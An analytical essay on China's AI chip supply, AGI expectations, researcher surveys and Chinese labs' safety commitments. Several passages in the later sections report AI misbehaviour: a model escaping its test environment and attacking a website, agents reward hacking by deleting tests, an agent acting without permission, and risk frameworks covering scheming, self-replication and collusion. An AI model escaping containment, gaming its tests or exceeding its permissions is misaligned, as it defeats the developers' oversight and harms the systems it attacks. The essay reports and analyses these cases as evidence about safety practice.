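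In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing also restricted the trade. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and decided on each import separately. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

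Nvidia ended its H200 sales to China in November. Washington issued new export rules on the 16th, days after Huang stepped down, and Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on the 17th, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The decision was Nvidia's own, since the US had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

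Chinese companies can now use the Nvidia chips they already own, Chinese-made chips, computers they can still rent abroad, and smuggled chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" cards (不合规的卡), so it needs Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies do. He doesn't say whose rules the cards break.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. He estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.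 The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American companies have not released, such as the internal OpenAI model that GeekRadar reported had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Liang thought DeepSeek was still well behind a competitor's larger, unreleased model. His estimates of China's overall lag varied, even within a single answer, from 6–12 months to two years, and he wanted to cut it to three to six months. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months is a larger gap in capability, because the leader improves more each month.

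Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the trial and error that led to good answers.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Reuters also reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Each side has a motive for its account, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and the developers want credit for their work.

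Liang's remarks fit the developers' account slightly better. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because the company trailed most in high-quality data for the later stages of training. It would have little reason to give them this work if copying American models' answers were enough. But which account is right matters less for who reaches AGI first. A company can distil only from a model it can query, so distillation can keep China within a few months of the lead but can't by itself put it ahead.

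### The odds at AGI-Next

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. Abridged translations appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

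Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called the question dangerous. When pressed for a number, he answered 20%, which he described as "already very optimistic". He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and that companies such as OpenAI put much of theirs into research on next-generation models. He said Alibaba used most of its compute to meet existing commitments to customers.

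Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "quite high", because Chinese teams copy proven methods quickly. But he thought China would need to make its own lithography machines if compute turned out to be the bottleneck, find business customers willing to pay, and produce more people willing to bet on unproven ideas. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged by 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

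Tang Jie of Zhipu gave no odds. He said in his own talk that China's success with open-source models had made some people think it had overtaken the United States, but that most of the best American models were closed and so harder to compare. ChinaTalk translates him as saying the gap "might still be widening", while Geopolitechs has him making the weaker claim that it "may not have narrowed". The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, didn't give odds either. He recalled that the internet also began in America and that China went on to produce WeChat.

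Lin's estimate is probably the most informative of these because he gave it against the mood of the event, remarking that a speaker on such an occasion isn't supposed to pour cold water on everything. But complaining about a lack of compute can also serve a speaker's interests, and Li closed the panel by calling for more of it. All four were predicting which country's company would lead, and none gave odds on AGI itself. Somebody could accept Lin's 20% while thinking AGI by 2031 is certain or impossible.

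### Disbelief or shortage?

In ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, the Skeptic pointed out that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The Believer answered that Chinese companies would build them if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had the chips. By one estimate it had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but their owners had spread them over many small clusters and left many underused. The Skeptic argued that China lacked belief in AGI, since no investor was willing to gather the chips in one place.

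Spending seemed to support the Skeptic. Alibaba planned to spend $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024 Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital investment, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. ChinaTalk's comparison makes the gap look smaller than it was, because it sets Alibaba's plan for later years against American spending in 2024. Alibaba spent less in the decade to 2024 than it planned to spend in the next three years, so Google alone spent more in 2024 than Alibaba had in ten years. Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan ($10.7 billion), according to its accounts, roughly a seventh of Amazon's.

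But a company that can't buy chips will also spend less on them. Liang said that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2026, its purchasing department would have done superbly. So low spending has the same two possible explanations as the missing clusters. Three kinds of evidence could help tell them apart.

The underused chips of 2024 are some evidence of weak demand, since companies that badly wanted compute should have bought any that was going unused. But those chips may not have been much use for a large training run, in which chips have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with 600 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full update is 1.2 terabytes. Sending it between two cities at 100 gigabits a second would take 96 seconds, while the calculation between updates might take only a few seconds. Engineers can make the chips exchange updates less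 often, but this makes training harder. A determined buyer could still have moved the chips into one building, so the Skeptic had a point in early 2025. By May 2026, however, Liang was describing a market in which even a buyer willing to pay extra couldn't get enough.

A company held back only by the rules on chip sales should buy as soon as they loosen. DeepSeek says it buys whatever it can, and ByteDance and Tencent took H200s when Beijing let them in. These purchases are good evidence that the companies are short of chips, but not that they expect AGI. Liang says a server pays for itself in ten months, so a company with no interest in AGI would buy one too. Evidence about AGI would have to come from how companies use the chips. One that expected AGI within a few years might turn customers away to free up compute for research, but by Lin's account Alibaba was putting customers ahead of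 research.

Chan said a government sprinting towards AGI would make companies combine their chips, and Beijing has still not done so. Liang complained that China has far too many companies building foundation models, each repeating the others' work with a small share of the country's compute, while three companies have most of America's. He expects competition to reduce the number of Chinese companies to three or four, but didn't suggest that the state was speeding this up.

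The distribution of Huawei's chips suggests even more strongly that Beijing has not chosen a company to build AGI. DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate, and the state has enough influence over Huawei to get DeepSeek more chips. But Liang said Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 of its 950s, equivalent to only 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and guessed that the large internet companies were getting more than 100,000. The chips seem to go to the companies with the biggest businesses.

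The chip shortage explains most of what Chinese companies have failed to build since 2025, so their lack of giant clusters is weak evidence of whether they expect AGI. The government, by contrast, chose to ration H200 imports. That choice is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next two or three years will decide who reaches AGI first, and fits better with a belief that AGI is further off and that China will need its own chip industry by then.

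Counting chips is also becoming a worse test. Zhipu runs one of its systems on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, the number the Skeptic was looking for. But Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei 950s to match one Nvidia GB300, so even if all of Zhipu's chips are as good as the 950, they are equivalent to about 25,000 GB300s. Zhipu also described the system as being for serving customers, not for training. And because Chinese companies train abroad, some of their largest clusters may be outside China.

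### What the shortage has done to expectations

People at the leading companies are more confident of reaching AGI eventually than of reaching it first. Liang told investors that overtaking the United States in every area was unrealistic while the gap in compute was roughly tenfold, though DeepSeek might lead in a few areas it chose. He was still certain of reaching AGI if his team stayed together, and thought other problems could delay it by about a year at most.

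Liang can hold both views because he thinks the next breakthrough, continual learning, depends more on ideas than on chips. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he compares such research to a "lucky dip" that anyone can enter. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory with few chips could find the missing method first. Keeping the lead would be harder, because DeepSeek publishes its work and an American company with 20 times the compute could apply the same method on a larger scale. Yao worries that too few people in China are looking for it. He said researchers there prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable and avoid ones like continual learning.

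However, confidence in staying close behind has risen. In a discussion on state television in January 2026, the entrepreneur Wang Qian recalled that two or three years earlier people had constantly asked whether China had enough talent for this kind of work. According to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, those doubts had largely gone, though the gaps in compute and semiconductors remained.

The shortage has also encouraged faith in efficiency. At AGI-Next, Tang proposed judging research by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources, and called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the limit of what models can do. Lin said being poor forces engineers to design algorithms and hardware together, which rich companies have little reason to do. Liang said China does the same work one to two years later with a twentieth of the compute.

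Greater efficiency helps Chinese companies keep up with American ones more than it helps them overtake. If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve training costs, American companies can halve their costs too, and the ratio between them stays at twenty to one. People who praise efficiency also don't treat it as a substitute for chips. Liang wants cheaper models partly because they let him train bigger ones, and Zhipu has since raised billions of dollars, in part to buy computing infrastructure.

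The evidence that chip shortages have pushed Chinese companies towards applications is weaker. Several speakers at AGI-Next called for a move from chatbots to agents that do practical work, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. But American companies, which have far more chips, moved to agents at about the same time, and Beijing was promoting AI Plus for other reasons. The best evidence for a link is Lin's description of customers' needs crowding out research at Alibaba. DeepSeek is a counterexample, because it is short of chips but still treats its products as a sideline.

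People have become more optimistic about Chinese-made chips, though those who sell them are the most optimistic. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome American restrictions on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That November Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). But six months later Liang, a Huawei customer, still described a severe shortage. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one practitioner rated them below Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

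Liang's optimism is more qualified, which makes it easier to believe. Developers used to avoid Chinese chips because most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek is rebuilding the software it needs in a simpler language called TileLang, and Liang expected the software problem to be visibly solved within a year. He estimated that DeepSeek would still need four Chinese chips to match one Nvidia chip and would face a two-year delay, and said he could accept paying double for the same performance.

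He expected production to remain the bottleneck from 2026 through 2028, but doubted it still would be in five years. If officials share that forecast, they have a reason to protect Huawei's market from the H200 while they wait for domestic chip production to catch up. That plan would fail if AGI arrived first, so Beijing's import policy is one of the better signs that it doesn't expect AGI in the 2020s.

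## What surveys of Chinese AI researchers show

Surveys are more direct evidence of expectations than chip orders and import rules, which show what companies and officials do but leave room to argue about what they expect. In surveys, researchers answer for themselves, including those who never give speeches. The best-known survey figures for Chinese researchers date from 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT. There may be newer surveys in Chinese that English-language writers have not covered.

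### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work and cost. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, so the results for China include people who had since moved abroad.

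Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, surveyed Chinese participants from May to July 2021. Zeng is Zeng Yi, who wants to build general AI by copying the brain. They shared a 13-question online survey, partly through the messaging app WeChat, and collected 1,032 valid responses. Only 29% of the respondents, about 300 people, worked in AI research or development. The sample also includes 63 people who hold honours from China's main computing and AI bodies and whom those bodies invited to take part. These 63 are the closest either survey comes to a panel of senior Chinese scientists.

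Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2130 could therefore have given either date.

### Whether it is possible, and whether to build it

More than 76% of the AI respondents in 2021 said strong AI could be achieved. Of the 62 honoured experts who answered, 50 (81%) said the same. Some doubters said that machines could never have consciousness or emotions, or that the human brain was too complex to imitate. Others mentioned risk and ethics, which are reasons not to build strong AI but don't make it impossible.

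Zeng and Sun also asked when strong AI would be achieved, and about 88% of the AI respondents chose a date. Up to one in ten may therefore have said that strong AI was impossible and then chosen a date anyway, perhaps because they could pick "after 2120", which committed them to very little. Some respondents may also have skipped one of the questions, which Zeng and Sun allowed.

Support for building strong AI was about as high as belief in it. Overall, 77% of respondents were in favour, as were 49 of 62 honoured experts. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but there were only about 55 of them.

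### When they expected it

In the 2016 survey, each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. Their "median" is the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

| Where respondents had studied | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
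| China | Every task | 2044 |
| United States | Every task | 2092 |
| Asia | Every task | 2046 |
| North America | Every task | 2090 |
| Asia | Every occupation | 2120 |
| North America | Every occupation | 2185 |

Seniority doesn't explain the difference between regions. After adjusting for seniority, citations, gender and question format, Grace and colleagues found that North Americans still gave dates nearly three times as far away as Asians did. But only 259 people answered the question about every task, and about 30% of all respondents had studied in Asia, so the Asian date probably comes from about 80 people and the Chinese one from fewer.

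In Zeng and Sun's survey, the most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They conclude that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign scholars did. This seems to contradict the 2016 result, but the two surveys conflict much less than that conclusion suggests, because 2050 is close to the 2016 dates for China and Asia. Zeng and Sun base their conclusion on a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which, they write, 90% of AI scholars put the date at around 2109. They compare this with the 88% of their own AI respondents who chose a date. But that 88% includes everyone who chose "after 2120", so it is the share who did not say "never" and gives no date to compare with Walsh's.

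In 2021, Zeng and Sun also asked the honoured experts which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Only three of the 62 chose humans, while ten chose rats, thirteen chose fruit flies and seventeen thought there would be no autonomous AI by then. The animal scale suits Zeng's own approach to AI better than it suits large models. For example, an expert could not use it to predict that a machine would write good software before it could navigate as well as a rat.

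AI Impacts published a regional breakdown for its 2023 survey, but only for Asia as a whole. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. Their overall median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. People who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016 the gap was 44 years, but that was between Asians and North Americans. The 2023 comparison group also included Europeans, whose dates in 2016 were between those of the other two groups.

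This was still the most recent large expert survey of timelines when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in early 2026. It is now out of date. In October 2023 its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help within 27 years. Only three years later, the Lean community certified Claude's proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician had guided the approach. Many respondents would presumably now give earlier dates for other milestones too.

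### How the wording changes the date

The table includes two wordings that produced very different dates. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

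Among people who had studied in Asia, the median forecast was 30 years when the question was about tasks and 104 years when it was about occupations. Changing the wording moved the median by 74 years, more than the 48-year difference between China and the United States on the question about tasks. Asking Chinese researchers about occupations and American researchers about tasks would probably have made the Americans appear to expect AGI sooner.

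It isn't clear why this happens. People who got the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace workers, although they were instructed not to. Some answers are also inconsistent. The Asian group expected automating AI researchers to take 109 years, five years longer than automating all occupations, which include AI researchers.

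The format of the question also affects the forecast. Suppose someone asks a researcher in 2023 when the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 50%, and she says 2040. Asked instead for the chance by 2033, 2043 and 2063, she might say 15%, 35% and 60%, which puts the 50% point at around 2055. In the 2023 round, the median forecast for the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they average the two.

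### How likely they thought catastrophe was

In 2021, 68% of Zeng and Sun's respondents said that strong AI posed an existential risk to humans, as did 44 of 61 honoured experts. Respondents outside the AI field were more likely to say so than those in it. Respondents had no way to indicate how large they thought the risk was, so a yes could mean a 1% or a 90% chance of disaster.

Almost the same share, 69%, said that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of them said yes to both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks disaster is possible but unlikely, and it helps explain why so many wanted to build something they considered an existential risk.

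The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives probabilities, though again only for Asia as a whole. When asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, people who had studied in Asia gave a median answer of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. In another question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with extinction as the example, was 5% in both the Asian and North American groups, and the Asian group also gave higher probabilities to good outcomes. The first question alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Asian researchers are twice as worried.

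In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue against asking for such probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers around the world what one thing worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

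### Who counts as Chinese, and who answers

O'Donovan and colleagues recorded where people worked. About 8% of those who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. A researcher who went from Tsinghua University to a job at Google would count as Chinese in the 2016 survey and American in this one. Place of work is probably more relevant to what China will do, though place of study may be a better guide to attitudes people formed early, if those attitudes produced the difference in 2016.

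O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English, so they would have missed many engineers who work entirely in Chinese. They compared people's main worries by gender, type of employer and attitudes, but not by country. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) likewise compared academics, industry staff and safety researchers without separating out Chinese respondents.

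Low response rates are another problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their final sample is 4.3% of the people they emailed. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, the rate was 15%, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and people in industry were 61% as likely. Researchers at Chinese companies, who build the models, are therefore probably scarce in the sample.

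A low response rate matters most if people with one opinion are more likely to reply than people with another. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2035, and 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey would then include 100 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 50 who don't, so it would report 67% instead of the true 50%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations. Zeng and Sun's response rate can't be known, because nobody can count the people who saw a link on WeChat and ignored it.

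Students are easier to reach than AI researchers, but their views are not a substitute for researchers' views. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Some of those students may now work at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but this result is about AI in general and gives no timeline for AGI.

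Interviews can explain why people hold their views, but they reach even fewer people than surveys do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One, a professor from China, said that people on Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies just wanted to make money. Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, and the professor was describing other people's views. The interview also took place a year before Zhipu told investors it would spend money on self-training.

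### Politics and translation

Logogram argues that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid publicly contradicting Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. In 2021 the Politburo had not yet endorsed general AI, so respondents had little official guidance to follow. Since March 2026 the Five-Year Plan has directed researchers to explore it, so anyone who now says that China should not build AGI is arguably criticising national policy.

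On questions about risk, the pressure could instead lead some respondents to exaggerate their worry about loss of control, because Xi has called for measures against it and the worry now has official approval. Zeng and Sun's survey was anonymous, which encourages honest answers if respondents believe it. But a state research institute helped run the survey, so some respondents may have been careful about what they said.

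Translation would also be harder now, because *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A survey that used the term without defining it would mix answers about the two. Describing what the machine can do, as AI Impacts does, avoids the problem.

### What a better survey would need

A good survey would draw names at random from a list that included staff at the main Chinese companies as well as university authors, and would record both where people studied and where they work. It would offer Chinese and English versions, define AGI and superintelligence separately, and ask for probabilities. The organisers would vary the wording between respondents to test how much it affected the answers. To measure a percentage to within five points, they would need about 385 replies. If people in China responded at the rate Asians did in 2023, that would take roughly 3,000 invitations.

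For politically sensitive questions, the organisers could use a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "China should slow down research on AGI." If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement, and nobody can tell which individuals do. But with 400 respondents the margin of error would typically be around 20 points either way, so a useful answer would take thousands of replies.

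Another, cheaper option would be to break down O'Donovan and colleagues' survey results by country. They asked whether AGI is inevitable, and several hundred of their respondents work in China. The breakdown would cover only English speakers, but the data would be three years newer than Zeng and Sun's.

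## Whether the companies pursuing AGI worry about losing control of it

In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, 68% of respondents thought strong AI posed an existential risk, and 77% favoured building it. The companies now trying to build it have published little about that risk. Several have signed safety promises, and Zhipu has delayed a release for safety reasons, but most of what the companies call safety work deals with other problems.

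The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. For AI companies it mainly means passing the regulator's content standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It can also mean preventing misuse, such as using a model to break into computers or design a weapon. Loss of control is a different problem, because the danger comes from the AI system itself. Testing whether a chatbot avoids banned political topics or refuses to write a computer virus doesn't show whether the same model, working for days as an agent, would let its operators switch it off.

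### What the companies have signed

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating how much of each severe risk they would consider intolerable, and how they would stay below that level. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. In 2025, compliance was patchy around the world and no Chinese signatory had kept its promises, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

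DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic version, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that its language closely resembled Seoul's. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them do harm, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. In July 2025 the organisers issued a slightly expanded text with more on preventing frontier risks, the severe dangers the most advanced models might pose.

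Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek backed the new text. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as signatories of the July 2025 version in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute may have carried over DeepSeek's signature from the original version.

Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed agent safety commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. These commitments relate more directly to control, because an agent acts without a person approving each step.

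The companies have not published their own policies that specify which test results would stop a release. Such a policy might, for example, commit the company to pausing training if a model copies itself to an outside server in more than 5% of trials. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found no published safety policy at any leading Chinese company around the time of DeepSeek's V3.2 model. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

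### How outsiders rate them

For the institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. One was Zeng Yi, who now also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table compares the three Chinese companies they graded with three American ones. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Zhipu, which the index calls Z.ai, answered it.

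| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D− | D− | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D− | D+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | D | C− | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Has published its own framework | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

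The existential safety grade is the most relevant to loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, its internal monitoring, and the safety research it does or supports. All three Chinese companies failed, as did Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, and no company did better than a D+. The institute describes all nine as trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The low American grades suggest that aiming for AGI doesn't reliably make companies prepare for losing control of it.

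Zhipu's overall grade had fallen from a D to a D− since the previous winter, and DeepSeek's from a D to an F. Alibaba's stayed at D−. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

The institute's main criticism of the three Chinese companies is that they leave extreme risks to the government, an approach it calls "complete passivity". But in the institute's summary of Chinese rules on existential safety, there were no binding regulations, technical standards or even drafts that applied, only strategic guidance and leaders' speeches. In mid-2026, the companies therefore had no binding rules to follow on loss of control.

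### What they tested in 2026

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during those two weeks, and Zhipu published its scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of such attacks.

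Zhipu's two-week delay in a very competitive market is fair evidence that it takes misuse seriously, but weaker evidence that it worries about losing control. Hacking is one of the skills a model would need to escape from its developers, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's GPT 6.0 model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Asia Society recounts. But hacking scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. To learn about control, Zhipu would need to test whether GLM-5.3 ever breaks into systems unasked. It would need to do this before releasing the weights, because it can't recall copies people have downloaded.

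The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). When one of Alibaba's agents acted without permission, the institute's reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed it". Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. It still failed on existential safety because none of this amounts to a plan for more capable systems.

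*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found no documented safety testing before DeepSeek released V3.2. But a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks (Chow, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*). These accounts can both be true, because Chinese companies do not publish the results of such evaluations. However, one anonymous source is weak evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the tests covered loss of control or what DeepSeek would have done after a bad result.

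DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking in agents, according to an October 2026 briefing by Wagner and Lindblad in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. For instance, an agent asked to fix a program until it passes its tests might delete the tests. This is a small version of the control problem, since the system is pursuing something other than its developers' aim. But an agent that deletes tests is also no use to customers, so DeepSeek could want to fix the problem without thinking about catastrophe at all.

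There is less evidence about the other companies. In late October Wagner and Lindblad reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyber attacks, another measure against misuse. MiniMax and Zhipu both had to discuss AI safety when they listed their shares, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described their filings as a new source on how such companies talk about it. Companies use such filings to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business, so a paragraph on AI risk may reflect legal caution more than worry among the founders.

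Outside organisations in China also test the companies' models. The state-backed institute CAICT has given risk ratings to 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors 15 leading Chinese and American developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that, across developers in both countries, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

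### Who has talked about control

Most of the founders have been silent about losing control of AGI, and Tang Jie of Zhipu is the clearest exception. He mentioned research on "superalignment" early on, and in November 2026 he warned about human oversight of self-improving AI. Both statements concern a complete loss of human control.

One reason he might worry is that his company, Zhipu, intends to train its next model in an environment that the previous model built, with people inspecting samples of the training material. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a loophole that rewards cheating, and inspectors check 500 tasks at random. The chance that none of those 500 is faulty is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The new model could then learn to cheat from the faulty tasks they missed, and go on to write its successor's training tasks.

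Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Other researchers at Zhipu may be working on superalignment, but the institute's reviewers found little sign of it. They did credit the company with some safety research built into its products and some protection against threats from models it uses internally.

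DeepSeek staff have warned about job losses and concentrated power rather than loss of control. The senior researcher who said in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years was describing a problem that can arise even if AI remains entirely under its owners' control. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, worried that a few companies would control the most advanced AI, which assumes that someone will control it.

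Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu both expect AI to improve itself, the prospect that most alarms many Western researchers. Neither has made the dangers part of his public case for AGI, though they may have discussed them in private.

### A state laboratory with red lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed body that also trains large models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, along with the results of its first tests. The companies have not done the same. AI Frontiers said these evaluations build on the best practices abroad.

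The framework covers seven areas of risk. Three are mainly about misuse or influence on people: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. The other four are about control:

- AI research that the system carries out without human supervision
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

Each area has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine release and monitoring are enough. If a model is in the yellow zone, between the two lines, developers have to add safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they have to suspend development, release or both. As an invented example, a model might cross the yellow line for self-replication if it copies itself to a new server when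 told to, and the red line if it does so unprompted and the copies survive attempts to delete them. In the first tests, no model crossed a red line, although some were in the yellow zone.

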